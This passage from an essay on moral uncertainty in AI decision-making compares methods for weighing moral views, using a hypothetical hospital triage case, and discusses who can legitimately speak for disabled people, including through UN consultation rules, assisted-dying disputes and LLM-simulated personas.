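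Nash voting also failed to compromise. In another version, the agent could do nothing, push a large man in front of the trolley, or divert it towards two people. Diverting it was second best on both theories, but Nash voting almost never chose it, even when the credences were nearly equal. In the treatment case, too, Nash voting could choose Rule A every time if the view favouring it had a credence of 0.8.

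Their second method, variance voting, extends the equal-variance rule to a series of decisions. It took account of the stakes and often chose the compromise, but it had a different flaw. The researchers added a "doomsday" action that would harm 300 people, a terrible choice on both theories. The agent never took it, but adding it changed what the agent did in many other cases. The extra option spread out the utilitarian scores so much that, after scaling, the differences between the other options' scores counted for less.

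A hospital could run into the same problem. Suppose someone adds Rule D, under which disabled patients get no treatment at all, and it scores 5 on the health-maximising view and −200 on the equal-regard view. Both views rank Rule D below Rule A, so nobody would choose it. But with Rule D on the list, Rule A beats Rule C by 0.92 to 0.63, so an official who wanted Rule A could get it chosen by proposing Rule D.

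These agents moved around tiny grids and used moral scores that the researchers wrote by hand. The experiments are good evidence about how the formulas behave, but they don't show that a language model would apply either method reliably. Ecoffet and Lehman do not recommend either method over the other, because they expect any method to lack something people want from it.

### When an unlikely view takes over

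Expected choiceworthiness has the opposite weakness to Nash voting. A view on which the stakes are enormous can determine the decision even if we give it hardly any credence. Philosophers call this problem *fanaticism*. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such et al., 2023) gives the example of a firefighting robot that has time to reach only one of two rooms. One room contains a collapsed person. Four people live in the other, but there is a 50% chance that they have already left.

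On a utilitarian view, the second room is slightly better, because the robot can expect to save two people there. On a view that treats rescuing someone in plain danger as a near-absolute duty, the first room is better by thousands of points. That gap is so large that the first room has the higher expected score, about −12 compared with −101 for the second, even though the robot has 99% credence in utilitarianism and only 1% in the duty.

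Szabo and colleagues prove that expected choiceworthiness is always vulnerable to this. Someone could add to any existing set of views others whose scores would settle the ranking, however small the credence those added views are allowed. In the treatment case, multiplying the equal-regard scores by 1,000 would make the hospital adopt Rule B at a credence of one in 500. Disabled patients might welcome that, but people who want them left untreated could inflate scores in the same way.

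The paper offers two alternatives. A trimmed mean drops the most extreme scores, up to a cutoff share of the credence at each end, and averages the rest. The highest-median rule uses the middle score, which has at most half the credence on either side. The median is never fanatical, but the paper acknowledges that once one view has more than half the credence, the other views have no effect. In the treatment case, the median selects Rule A. The trimmed mean does too if the cutoff is 0.2 or higher, but a lower cutoff leaves the sums unchanged.

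This is a poor result for an affected minority. Statisticians trim extreme values because they are often mistakes, but a severe objection from the few people who bear a burden looks just like an extreme value. These methods cannot distinguish a victim's objection from a fanatic's. Equalising variance handles exaggeration better, because multiplying all of a view's scores by 1,000 makes no difference after rescaling, but it remains vulnerable to tricks like Rule D.

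### Bargaining in a moral parliament

Nick Bostrom suggested a different approach in 2006, and Newberry and Ord give it a fuller form. One imagines a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to its credence. They negotiate, trade votes and propose new options, then vote. The delegates believe that a lottery will decide the matter, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the vote. This gives even a large majority a reason to bargain with a small minority. In fact, the option with the most votes wins, so there is no risk that the lottery will land on something almost nobody supported. (Real legislators would soon notice the deception, but imaginary ones needn't.)

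In Newberry and Ord's example, a woman named Kira is choosing dinner. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that vertebrates count too, 10% that all animals do, and 20% that eating pork is forbidden. If she followed the view she finds most likely, she would choose pork pie, which she would enjoy most. Linguine with clams has the best chance of being permissible, at 50%. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably settle on lentil curry, which few delegates rank first but none strongly opposes.

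The treatment case is harder to settle. If its 80 health-maximising and 20 equal-regard delegates made no deal, they would expect an 80% chance of Rule A and a 20% chance of Rule B. On the health-maximising view, that lottery is worth 8, the same as Rule C. On the equal-regard view, it is worth −48, compared with −5 for Rule C. So the minority has much to gain from a compromise, and the majority can hold out for better terms. Both sides would expect to do better than with no deal whether 40 or 20 of the majority joined the minority in voting for Rule C. But with 40, Rule C would win by 60 votes to 40, while with 20, Rule A would win by the same margin. The proposal does not specify which of these bargains the delegates would strike.

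Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, provide a formula that does. It takes each view's gain over a default outcome (what happens if there is no deal), raises the gain to the power of the view's credence, and chooses the option with the highest product. This is the Nash product again, applied to moral views instead of people. It permits lotteries between options, and no view may end up worse off than under the default. For the treatment case, everything depends on the default:

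| Outcome if there is no deal | Result of bargaining |
|---|---|
| Rule A | Rule A |
| Rule B | Rule B |
| The worst available score on each view | Rule C |
| An 80:20 lottery between Rules A and B | A lottery: 63% Rule A, 37% Rule C |

When countries or companies bargain, there is usually a fact about what will happen if the talks fail. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt concede that moral views bargain only in a metaphorical sense, so no such fact exists and the theorist has to pick a default. Existing policy is a natural default for a hospital, but it favours whoever wrote the policy. A hospital that already used Rule A would keep it, because any change would be a loss on the health-maximising view.

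The result also depends on which decisions the bargain covers. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's cases, Jenny has equal credence in two views and must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and where to donate a million dollars. A different choice matters much more under each view. If she bargains over each choice separately, the formula yields a coin toss both times. If she bargains over them together, she follows each view on the choice that matters most under it. A hospital could likewise trade clinic opening hours against triage rules, which should help a view on which one policy is seriously wrong and the rest hardly matter. But whoever sets the agenda would decide whether that trade was possible. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness, though they don't think the case is clear-cut.

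### Who sets the credences?

All these methods need credences, and the obvious people to supply them are the experts whose consensus is in doubt. If those experts underestimate the chance that they are wrong, the hedge will give dissenting views too little weight.

Experts who maximise expected choiceworthiness would have to be very overconfident to do damage in this case. Choosing Rule C over Rule A loses 2 points on the health-maximising view and gains 55 on the equal-regard view, so the method favours Rule A only if the credence in the equal-regard view is below 2/57, or about 3.5%. Experts who admitted even a one-in-twenty chance of being wrong would choose Rule C, the compromise. But people who think a question is settled often admit less than that, and a panel of eugenicists in 1924 would hardly have given 3.5% credence to the objections of the people it meant to sterilise.

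Experts can also determine the outcome through the scores they assign. If they considered the insult to disabled patients minor and gave Rule A only −10 on the equal-regard view, Rule A would beat Rule C by 6 to 5.4 with the credences unchanged. This may be the more likely mistake, given how often professionals have misjudged life with a disability.

In *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) trained language models to judge actions by utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, then combined the outputs by expected choiceworthiness. They gave the three theories equal credence because a survey of philosophers had found roughly equal support for each, at 32%, 31% and 37%. This is a reasonable way to summarise a profession's opinion, but it means the hedge still depends on expert consensus. A view that few philosophers hold would get almost no weight, and one missing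 from the survey would get none.

Ecoffet and Lehman suggest surveying "relevant stakeholders" as an alternative to using the designer's own beliefs. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) similarly treat a credence as the share of a population that supports a theory. This takes the decision away from experts, but it makes a view's weight depend on how many people hold it. If only the ten disabled people among the hundred held the equal-regard view, its credence would be 0.1. Expected choiceworthiness would still select Rule C, while the equal-variance rule would select Rule A.

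The record of past consensus is another source of evidence about how confident to be. If experts had been wrong in one out of ten comparable cases, they should not be 99% sure this time. But nobody has a fair sample of comparable cases, because the famous ones, such as eugenics, are the ones experts got wrong.

Designers might instead guarantee a minimum credence, say 0.05, to any moral view that is common in an affected group. Under expected choiceworthiness, that would be enough for Rule C to win, but a group with a guaranteed credence could gain by exaggerating its scores. The equal-variance rule removes most of the incentive to exaggerate, but under it Rule C wins only if the equal-regard view has a credence of about 0.19. Designers could not guarantee that much to every dissenting group, because the guarantees would soon add up to more than 1.

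Szabo and Modgil propose letting credences vary with the situation and the action being evaluated. They imagine a robot in a burning hospital during a blockade. It can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin that dozens of diabetics may need. The robot has too little computing power to predict how long the blockade will last, so its utilitarian estimate of the insulin's value is unreliable. When the robot evaluates saving the insulin, they multiply its credence in the utilitarian view by 0.1 and then rescale all the credences to add up to 1, which lowers a credence of 0.6 to about 0.13.

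Adjusting a view's credence separately for each option could help disabled patients where the consensus has a bad record. Suppose the equal-regard view has a credence of only 0.03, so that Rule A beats Rule C by 7.9 to 7.6. The health-maximising case for Rule A depends on scores for life with a disability, which outsiders tend to set too low. If the designers halve the health-maximising view's credence only when evaluating Rule A, Rule A's total falls to 5.9 and Rule C wins. They would need a reason for halving it that did not depend on the result, just as they would for giving people extra votes. Experts could also use the method to discount the dissenting view.

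Oddly, the method can select an option that every view ranks lower, a result Szabo and Modgil prove and then defend. In a second version of the robot's dilemma, both theories favour saving the insulin, yet the patient's room wins by 2.61 to 2.2, because the adjustment gives the most weight to different theories in different rooms. They compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every subgroup reverses in the total. At the University of California, Berkeley, women had higher admission rates than men within departments but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments that were hard to get into.

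The comparison explains how the reversal happens but does little to justify it. People usually conclude from the Berkeley case that the overall figure was misleading and the departments' figures were the ones to trust. By the same reasoning, one should trust the theories when they all agree. A hospital would also find it hard to tell a patient that it had rejected a rule that was better for her on every moral view it considered.

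### What developers say about moral uncertainty

In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to treat moral questions as open and to hold calibrated uncertainty across different views instead of adopting a fixed framework. In its behaviour, however, Claude should keep a very strong default towards acting conventionally and respecting basic values that most people share. If its reasoning leads to a conclusion in serious conflict with those values, Claude should suspect the reasoning.

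That caution is sensible for a system that talks to millions of people and could be argued into something terrible. Because the standard is what most people accept, experts could not persuade Claude to abandon ordinary decency just by agreeing with each other. But a minority with a justified complaint that most people have not yet recognised would also struggle to persuade it. The constitution doesn't list credences or give a formula for combining them, so it is hard to predict how Claude would treat such a complaint.

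The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec deal more with how a model describes disagreement. On questions of value, the model should fairly present views that significant numbers of people hold, giving each attention in proportion to its support. It should say clearly that fundamental violations of human rights are wrong. A small group's objection to a triage formula might therefore get only a sentence or two, unless the model recognised it as a question of rights. The outcome under Caputo's proposed meta-principles also depends heavily on whether the model recognises this.

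### Representing a view is not the same as hearing a person

A credence gives a moral view weight without giving anyone standing. In the treatment case, the designers decided what the equal-regard view was and how badly Rule C scored on it. The compromise looked good partly because they hadn't asked disabled patients with short life expectancies, who might think that −5 greatly understates what is wrong with a rule that puts them at the back of the queue. If these patients scored it at −40, Rule C's total would be −1.6, and expected choiceworthiness would select Rule B.

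The system that Takeshita and colleagues built shows how much a model of a theory can differ from the theory. Utilitarianism counts the well-being of everyone an action affects, but the crowdworkers who produced the training data rated only the well-being of the person described in each sentence. The researchers acknowledge the problem and used the data because they knew of no other dataset based on ethical theories. A utilitarian philosopher would have noticed the difference straight away, but a theory can be modeled without consulting anyone who would object to its being misrepresented.

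Szabo and Modgil make a related criticism of their own field. Researchers on moral uncertainty usually represent a theory "thinly", as a list of scores without the reasons for them. They suggest that AI systems should also learn from dialogue. In their example, an assistant reminds a user named Sally that she has previously chosen holidays for good-value hotels. She answers that she will hardly be in the hotel this time, so the carbon footprint matters more. The assistant could not have learned this from her past choices. A disabled patient could similarly explain which part of Rule C she objects to, or suggest a rule that nobody had listed. But Sally is planning her own holiday and can ignore the assistant, whereas the patient is talking to a system that advises someone else about her treatment.

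That difference matters for legitimacy as well as accuracy. Barrett and Schmidt contrast moral uncertainty, which concerns what an individual should do when unsure about morality, with public justification, the principle that a state may act only in ways it can justify to all reasonable people. Hedging deals with a hospital's own doubts, but a patient it turns away may not share them, and the hospital still owes her a reason she could accept. Telling her that it gave her view a credence of 0.2 is unlikely to be enough, particularly if she had no part in choosing the number.

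## Who speaks for an affected group when its members disagree or cannot speak?

A hospital that wants disabled patients' views on its triage rules cannot talk to all of them, so it has to decide whom to ask. Whoever answers is a *proxy*, meaning a person, organisation or model that speaks for an affected group. Carrie Buck's lawyer was a proxy who worked for the other side. Dr Morgan, another proxy, sincerely opposed sterilisation but wanted the same people kept in institutions.

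### What the UN Convention requires

The most developed legal answer is in the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 2006. Article 4(3) requires governments to consult disabled people closely, and involve them actively, in decisions that concern them, through their "representative organizations". The treaty doesn't define that term. *General comment No. 7* (2018), by the Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, the group of experts that monitors the treaty, defines it. The comment guides governments but does not bind them as the treaty does.

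The Committee separates organisations *of* disabled people from organisations *for* them. Disabled people must lead and govern the first kind and make up a clear majority of its members. Organisations *for* disabled people provide services or campaign on their behalf, and may put their own interests first. A charity that runs care homes, for instance, has a reason to defend them. The Committee accepts organisations that include relatives of people with intellectual disabilities or dementia, if those people want the support, but it expects the relatives to help them express their own views.

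Governments should consult before they approve a law or policy, and early enough to affect it. They should provide information in forms such as Braille and plain language, and pay people's costs of taking part. A government that thinks a measure needs no consultation must prove that the measure would not disproportionately affect disabled people. Afterwards, officials must explain their decision and how they considered the organisations' views. The Committee allows no exception for lack of money.

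Of the four strengths of standing, this is evidential weight with a duty to give reasons. Officials should give the organisations' views "due weight" and may not treat the consultation as a formality, but they can still decide against those views. The duty to explain at least makes it harder for them to give testimony almost no weight without anyone noticing.

Governments have often failed to consult disabled people adequately. The Committee observed "an important gap" between the treaty's aims and what states had done, and attributed it partly to a lack of meaningful consultation. The International Disability Alliance, a network of disabled people's organisations, surveyed more than 500 such organisations and called its report *Increasingly Consulted, But Not Yet Participating* (2020). Both bodies want governments to consult more, so they are not neutral judges, but a British case supports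 them. More than 14,000 people answered a government survey before the UK published its National Disability Strategy in 2021. Disabled claimants complained that the survey had not told them what the government was proposing. The High Court agreed and declared the strategy unlawful in 2022. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in 2023 because it considered the survey a way to gather information, not a consultation that had to meet legal standards.

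The Committee would prefer each country to have a single, united coalition of disabled people's organisations to help monitor the treaty. Officials find one body easier to consult and harder to ignore than many separate ones. But the Committee recognises that a coalition can speak only on matters its members have decided together, and cannot represent individuals. A coalition is therefore of little use on a question that divides its members.

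### Disabled people on both sides of assisted dying

Canada legalised medical assistance in dying (MAID) in 2016 for people whose natural deaths were reasonably foreseeable. Jean Truchon, who had cerebral palsy, and Nicole Gladu, who had post-polio syndrome, argued in a Quebec court that this requirement violated their rights, and won in 2019. Parliament responded in 2021 by creating a second route, known as track 2, for people who have a serious and incurable condition but are not near death.

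Other disabled people want track 2 abolished. Inclusion Canada (2026), a federation founded by families of people with intellectual disabilities, is one of track 2's main opponents. According to Ritchie's *Canada's MAID laws on 'a collision course' as Parliament awaits legal challenges* (2026), the federation is leading a court case arguing that the law is discriminatory because only disabled people are eligible for track 2. When other people who are not dying say they want to die, doctors try to prevent it. The UN committee that wrote General Comment No. 7 called on Canada in 2025 to repeal track 2 and concentrate on disability support. Disability groups have also reported cases of disabled patients being offered assisted dying without asking for it, according to Capital FM's *Canada suspends plans to expand assisted dying to people with mental illness* (2026).

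Canada's assisted dying law still excludes people whose only condition is a mental illness, but the exclusion expires on 17 March 2027 unless Parliament acts. Inclusion Canada and 89 other disability and mental health organisations asked the government to keep it. Claire Brosseau, a 49-year-old with bipolar disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder, wants to be eligible. Alberga reports in *Ontario court denies Toronto woman's motion to apply for MAID* (2026) that a judge refused her an exemption in September but ordered the government to respond to her wider constitutional challenge. Lisa Marr, a retired paramedic who has seen more than twenty psychiatrists, told CityNews in *'A stab in the back'* (2026) that the government's decision to keep the exclusion was "a stab in the back". The 90 organisations may represent many people, but they do not represent Brosseau or Marr on this question.

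In October 2026 the government introduced Bill C-41, which would make the exclusion indefinite. The bill would also let people with an incurable illness request MAID in advance, before they lose the capacity to consent, a change Inclusion Canada opposes. MPs sent the bill to committee by 225 votes to 89, according to The Canadian Press' *Liberal MAID committee chair wants separate votes for mental illness, diseases* (2026). It was still in committee in late November.

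In England and Wales, the dispute was over assisted dying for adults with less than six months to live, who would have needed the approval of two doctors and an expert panel. An earlier bill passed the Commons by 23 votes but ran out of time in the Lords, according to Clarke's *Assisted dying bill 'fundamentally deficient', veteran MPs warn*. MPs rejected its successor by 286 votes to 270 on 11 September 2026, according to Hits Radio's *MPs reject attempt to legalise assisted dying in England and Wales*. Marsha de Cordova, an MP who lives with sight loss, had argued against the bill in *Don't gamble disabled lives on an unfit 'Assisted Dying' Bill*, citing the government's own assessment that disabled people may be more susceptible to feeling like a burden. But the sociologist Tom Shakespeare, who is also disabled, supports legalisation for terminally ill people.

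Polls have not settled which side speaks for more disabled people. *Almost eight in ten say disabled people need better care*, by Eales and Dawson, reports an August 2026 survey of 2,071 UK adults. Of those with a disability or health condition, 81% wanted Parliament to improve disabled people's access to care before introducing assisted suicide, compared with 78% of the whole sample. Not Dead Yet UK, a disability rights group that opposes legalisation, commissioned the survey, and people who support assisted dying could easily agree with that statement. Dignity in Dying, which campaigns for legalisation, cites polls in which most disabled people support it. Ritchie reports a Canadian poll in which 84% supported medical assistance in dying for people who are suffering intolerably but not near death, but that figure is for the general public, not disabled people specifically.

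Better polling would not resolve the hardest part of the disagreement. Truchon, Gladu and Brosseau claimed the right to make decisions about their own lives. Their opponents say that a law permitting those decisions puts other disabled people under pressure. If 70% of disabled people supported legalisation, the other 30% could still face that pressure, and Brosseau could still be entitled to a choice even if 70% opposed it.

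Opponents also argue that some people ask to die because they cannot get the care they need to live, which would make the request an adaptive preference. This is probably true of some requests, and providing the care would test whether it is, as in Rivlin's case. The argument is less convincing for Marr, who says she has spent decades trying treatments. A disability organisation that dismissed her testimony on this ground would be treating her the way Asch's critics treated contented disabled people.

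### Cochlear implants for deaf children

A cochlear implant is an electronic device that turns sound into signals for the auditory nerve. When a child is born deaf, surgeons usually implant one in the first few years of life, because the brain learns to use the signals much better then. Waiting until the child is old enough to choose would take away most of the benefit, so somebody else has to decide. More than nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents, many of whom have never met a deaf adult.

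After US regulators approved cochlear implants for young children in 1990, the National Association of the Deaf condemned the decision. Many of its members saw themselves as a linguistic minority rather than patients. In 2000 the association accepted that parents could choose implants, but it continued to press for deaf children's language and literacy.

Deaf adults, parents and the deaf child have different interests. Deaf adults want their language and institutions to survive, which is harder if most deaf children grow up without signing. The philosopher Robert Sparrow defended this concern in *Defending Deaf Culture* (2005). Parents usually want to talk to their child in the language they already speak. The child needs a language early, whether signed or spoken, and will later benefit from being able to join either the deaf or the hearing community.

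One compromise is to give the child an implant and also teach sign language, but researchers disagree about whether signing hinders speech. Ann Geers and colleagues (2017) followed 97 children with implants. More than 70% of those whose families had not signed with them later spoke as well as hearing children of their age, compared with 39% of those whose families had signed for three years or more. Signing may have displaced speech, or families may have kept signing when speech was going badly. Kathryn Davidson and colleagues (2014) found that children with implants who had learned to sign from deaf parents developed spoken English about as well as hearing children of deaf parents, but they studied only five such children with implants.

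Deaf adults know more than almost any hearing parent about growing up deaf in a hearing family, so their testimony deserves a good deal of weight. But they should not have a veto over whether a deaf child gets a cochlear implant, because a child has no duty to keep a community going. Many older deaf adults also never had an implant as children. Young adults who did come closest to speaking for the child, and a hospital could easily overlook them if it consulted only parents and the established associations.

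### People who cannot state a view

Some people with profound cognitive disabilities will never be able to say what they think of a policy. The philosopher Eva Kittay has written about her daughter Sesha, who does not speak and needs help with every part of daily life. In *The Personal Is Philosophical Is Political* (2009), Kittay criticised philosophers, particularly Peter Singer and Jeff McMahan, for comparing people like Sesha, about whom they knew very little, with animals. She asked them to learn about the people they used as examples and to admit what they did not know.

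Kittay's case for close carers rests on knowledge that takes years to gain. A carer learns what a particular sound or turn of the head means, and which music makes the person laugh. A doctor who meets the person for twenty minutes may see only what the person cannot do. In *Love's Labor* (1999), Kittay describes an ideal carer whose own needs do not get in the way of seeing the other person's, and argues that society must support carers for them to come close to this ideal.

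Carers who love someone can still misread them. In the early 1990s, many carers believed that people with severe autism could type whole sentences if a helper steadied their hand. Douglas Wheeler and colleagues (1993) tested this by showing one picture to each person and another to the helper, who could not see the first. When the pictures differed, nobody typed the right answer, and some typed the name of what the helper had seen. The helpers had been writing the messages themselves without knowing it.

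Carers can also be too pessimistic. Western Standard's *Doctor 'alarmed' Liberal MAiD bill doesn't protect dementia patients* reports that Catherine Ferrier, a physician who treats people with dementia, told the committee examining Bill C-41 that these patients rate their quality of life higher than their carers do. She was arguing against advance requests, but the article cites a British study of more than 1,000 pairs of patients and carers that found the same. The emergency workers who underestimated life with a spinal injury were strangers to their patients, but carers make a similar error, so closeness evidently doesn't remove it altogether.

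A carer's interests may also be hard to separate from the person's. In 2004, at her parents' request, doctors in Seattle gave Ashley, a profoundly disabled six-year-old, hormones to stop her growing and removed her uterus and breast buds. Her parents said that a smaller body would be more comfortable for her and easier for them to lift, so that they could keep her at home. The hospital's ethics committee agreed, but no court heard anyone argue Ashley's side before the operation. It later emerged that the hospital should have obtained a court order before sterilising her. Kittay opposed the treatment in *Forever Small* (2011), although she knew how hard it was to lift an adult daughter. She and Ashley's parents both had the kind of knowledge she values, but they reached opposite conclusions.

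Advance requests use a different proxy, the person's earlier self. Inclusion Canada cites a Dutch case in which a doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with dementia under her advance request, though at times she had indicated that she did not want to die. The Dutch Supreme Court cleared the doctor in 2020. Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that earlier wishes should prevail, because people care about the shape of their whole lives. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that this neglects the person as she is now, who may be enjoying herself. When the woman made her request, she knew her own values better than any carer could, but she had never lived with advanced dementia.

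### Speaking for others and elite capture

In *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991), the philosopher Linda Alcoff takes seriously but rejects the conclusion that nobody should ever speak for anyone else, which these cases could suggest. She argues that a speaker's social position affects what listeners take the words to mean and whether they believe them, and that privileged people who speak for oppressed people have often made the oppression worse. But someone who refuses to speak for others may be abandoning people who need help. If everyone refused, Sesha Kittay would have no one to speak for her, and she cannot speak for herself.

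Alcoff recommends that people who want to speak for others examine their motives, consider how their own position affects what they say, remain accountable for it, and look at its effects. Dr Morgan's recommendation of institutions would be hard to defend on that last point. Alcoff thinks it is better, where possible, to speak with people than for them.

Choosing a spokesman from within the group does not solve the problem either. Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, a philosopher at Georgetown University, borrows the term *elite capture* from research on development aid, where it describes well-placed people taking control of benefits meant for everyone. In *Elite Capture* (2022), he applies it to the habit of deferring to whichever member of a marginalised group happens to be present. Most members are never present when people defer in this way, and those who are have usually had advantages the others lacked.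 Táíwò includes himself, a Black professor whom colleagues sometimes treat as a spokesman for people whose lives are very unlike his.

Disability ethics is open to the same criticism. Asch, Johnson and Stramondo made their arguments as academics or lawyers, and the disabled people who judged GPT-4o's comments on ableism all had university degrees. The woman in Pendleton whose doctor refused her a ventilator had intellectual disabilities. People like her are probably the most at risk from a bad triage rule and the least likely to sit on the panel that writes it. For this reason, the Committee asks governments to support self-advocacy groups of people with intellectual disabilities, and notes that some countries deny these groups legal status.

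Táíwò would rather build institutions that give more people power than refine the etiquette of who speaks in existing ones. His example is Flint, Michigan, where residents, who needed clean pipes more than respectful attention, worked with scientists to prove that their tap water was poisoned.

His argument is easy to misuse, because an official could dismiss disabled people who argue well as too privileged to be representative and those who argue badly as uninformed. Better-placed members may also win changes that help the whole group, such as the Americans with Disabilities Act. Capture is most likely to do harm when spokespeople's interests differ from other members'. For example, a lawyer with a physical disability and a nursing-home resident with dementia may well have different interests in triage rules.

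### Could a language model stand in for the group?

A language model is always available, costs little and can answer as if it belonged to a group that is hard to reach. Giving models autistic personas did not make them noticeably better at recognising ableism, but that test used the narrow task of classifying sentences. In *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations*, Park, Beltran and colleagues (2026) used a more open-ended task. They had GPT-4o-mini play four students, one of them autistic, working on a group assignment. They ran the simulation 120 times and questioned characters about each conversation afterwards.

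| What the characters reported | Result |
|---|---|
| Non-autistic student had difficulty working with another non-autistic student | 43% of the time |
| Non-autistic student had difficulty working with the autistic student | 58% |
| Non-autistic student treated the autistic student differently because of autism | 77% |
| Autistic student's rating of how well the others treated them | 9.2 out of 10 |
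| Autistic student's rating of how differently the others treated them because of autism | 2.2 out of 10 |

The autistic characters needed reassurance and help, and were often grateful for it. Park and colleagues conclude that the model represents autistic people as socially dependent. They propose designing models around the "double empathy problem", the idea that misunderstandings between autistic and non-autistic people come from both sides.

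The study did not compare the model with autistic people, so it did not measure how accurately a model can simulate them. It tested only one small model, which newer models have since surpassed. Several of the questions named autism as a possible cause of difficulty, which may have encouraged answers that attributed difficulty to autism. The first two rows of the table come from a question that did not mention autism, so they are better evidence of an underlying assumption.

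Still, the results illustrate a serious danger in simulated consultation, which is that a stand-in can leave out the resentment a college most needs to hear about. If a college had asked these autistic characters whether it treated autistic students well, they would have rated it highly, even though the other characters said they usually treated the autistic characters differently. George Mallory's letter to Priddy was valuable because nobody at the Colony would have thought to write it.

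Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson (2025) compared four models with 3,200 participants from a range of demographic groups. When asked to speak as members of a group, the models often gave answers closer to what outsiders imagine the group thinks than to what its members said. Their answers also varied less than real people's do. Running a model a thousand times is therefore closer to repeating one opinion than to surveying a thousand people.

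Prediction may work better for one person than for a group. Brian Earp and colleagues (2024) propose training a model on someone's own writing to estimate which treatment they would want if they became unconscious. The model would not need to be very accurate to match relatives. David Shalowitz and colleagues (2006) pooled studies in which patients could still answer for themselves, and found that relatives and other surrogates guessed the patients' choices correctly 68% of the time. But the model needs a record of what the person thought, so it would not work for Sesha Kittay, who has never written anything.

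Even an accurate model would only provide evidence about a group, without giving the group a say. Members cannot question it about why it conceded a point, or vote it out. Helping people speak for themselves is a more promising use. Park and colleagues cite research in which communication aids based on language models greatly reduced the effort autistic people needed to communicate. But developers of such aids should repeat Wheeler's test, because a system that completes people's sentences could replace what they meant to say with its own text.

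### Safeguards and what they cost

The simplest safeguard is to report disagreement within a group instead of one position. In the invented hospital case, the ten disabled people's average ratings of Rule A (expected QALYs) and Rule B (chance of survival) could conceal a split:

| | People | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the group | 8 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Young patients with a poor chance of survival | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
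| Group average | 10 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The two young patients might live for decades if treatment worked, so Rule A gives them some hope and Rule B very little. A spokesperson who reported only the averages would be asking for the rule these two patients fear most. Once the disagreement is reported, maximin no longer favours Rule B, because each rule has somebody who rates it 0, and the hospital would have reason to look for a third rule.

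Parliaments already publish disagreement in this way. In June 2026, a Canadian parliamentary committee recommended that MAID remain closed to people whose only medical condition is a mental illness. Three of its senators published a *Dissenting Report* (Moodie, Wallin and Wells, 2026) alongside the majority's, criticising the committee's process and evidence and asking the government to refer the question to the Supreme Court. Disabled people's organisations could also attach minority statements to their submissions.

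Publishing disagreement within a group would reduce its representatives' influence somewhat. An official who wants to ignore the group can quote its dissenters, and a movement that has fought for decades to be heard may reasonably not want to publicize their views. Members of small minorities within the group could also become identifiable. But a group that claims unanimity and turns out to be divided loses credibility, and its dissenters lose their only route to the decision-makers.

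Hospitals and developers could also recruit some participants at random from the people a rule would affect, not only through organisations. That would reach people who don't join organisations, including those in institutions. Random recruitment requires money, accessible meetings and time for participants to learn the subject, and experts may intimidate a randomly chosen patient more easily than an experienced campaigner. Including both kinds of member would make it harder for either kind to control the panel.

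Organisations that speak for a group should disclose their funders and let members remove their leaders. The Committee asks states to fund disabled people's organisations while leaving them free to set their own agendas, and to provide ways to expose conflicts of interest. These checks burden small volunteer-run groups, and a government could use them to exclude its critics. Developers who use simulated answers should label them and never count them as answers from participants, though this would make their consultations look smaller and cost more.

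People who cannot state a view need more than one proxy. A close carer can explain what the person's behaviour means, and an independent advocate can ask whether the evidence supports that reading and whether the carer benefits from it. The institution must not choose or pay the advocate in the way the Colony's board did. Before an irreversible decision like the one made for Ashley, a court should hear from both proxies. Families may reasonably find this insulting, since most know the person far better than any judge will. Patients in an emergency may not have time for a hearing, so the requirement should apply only to operations that can wait.
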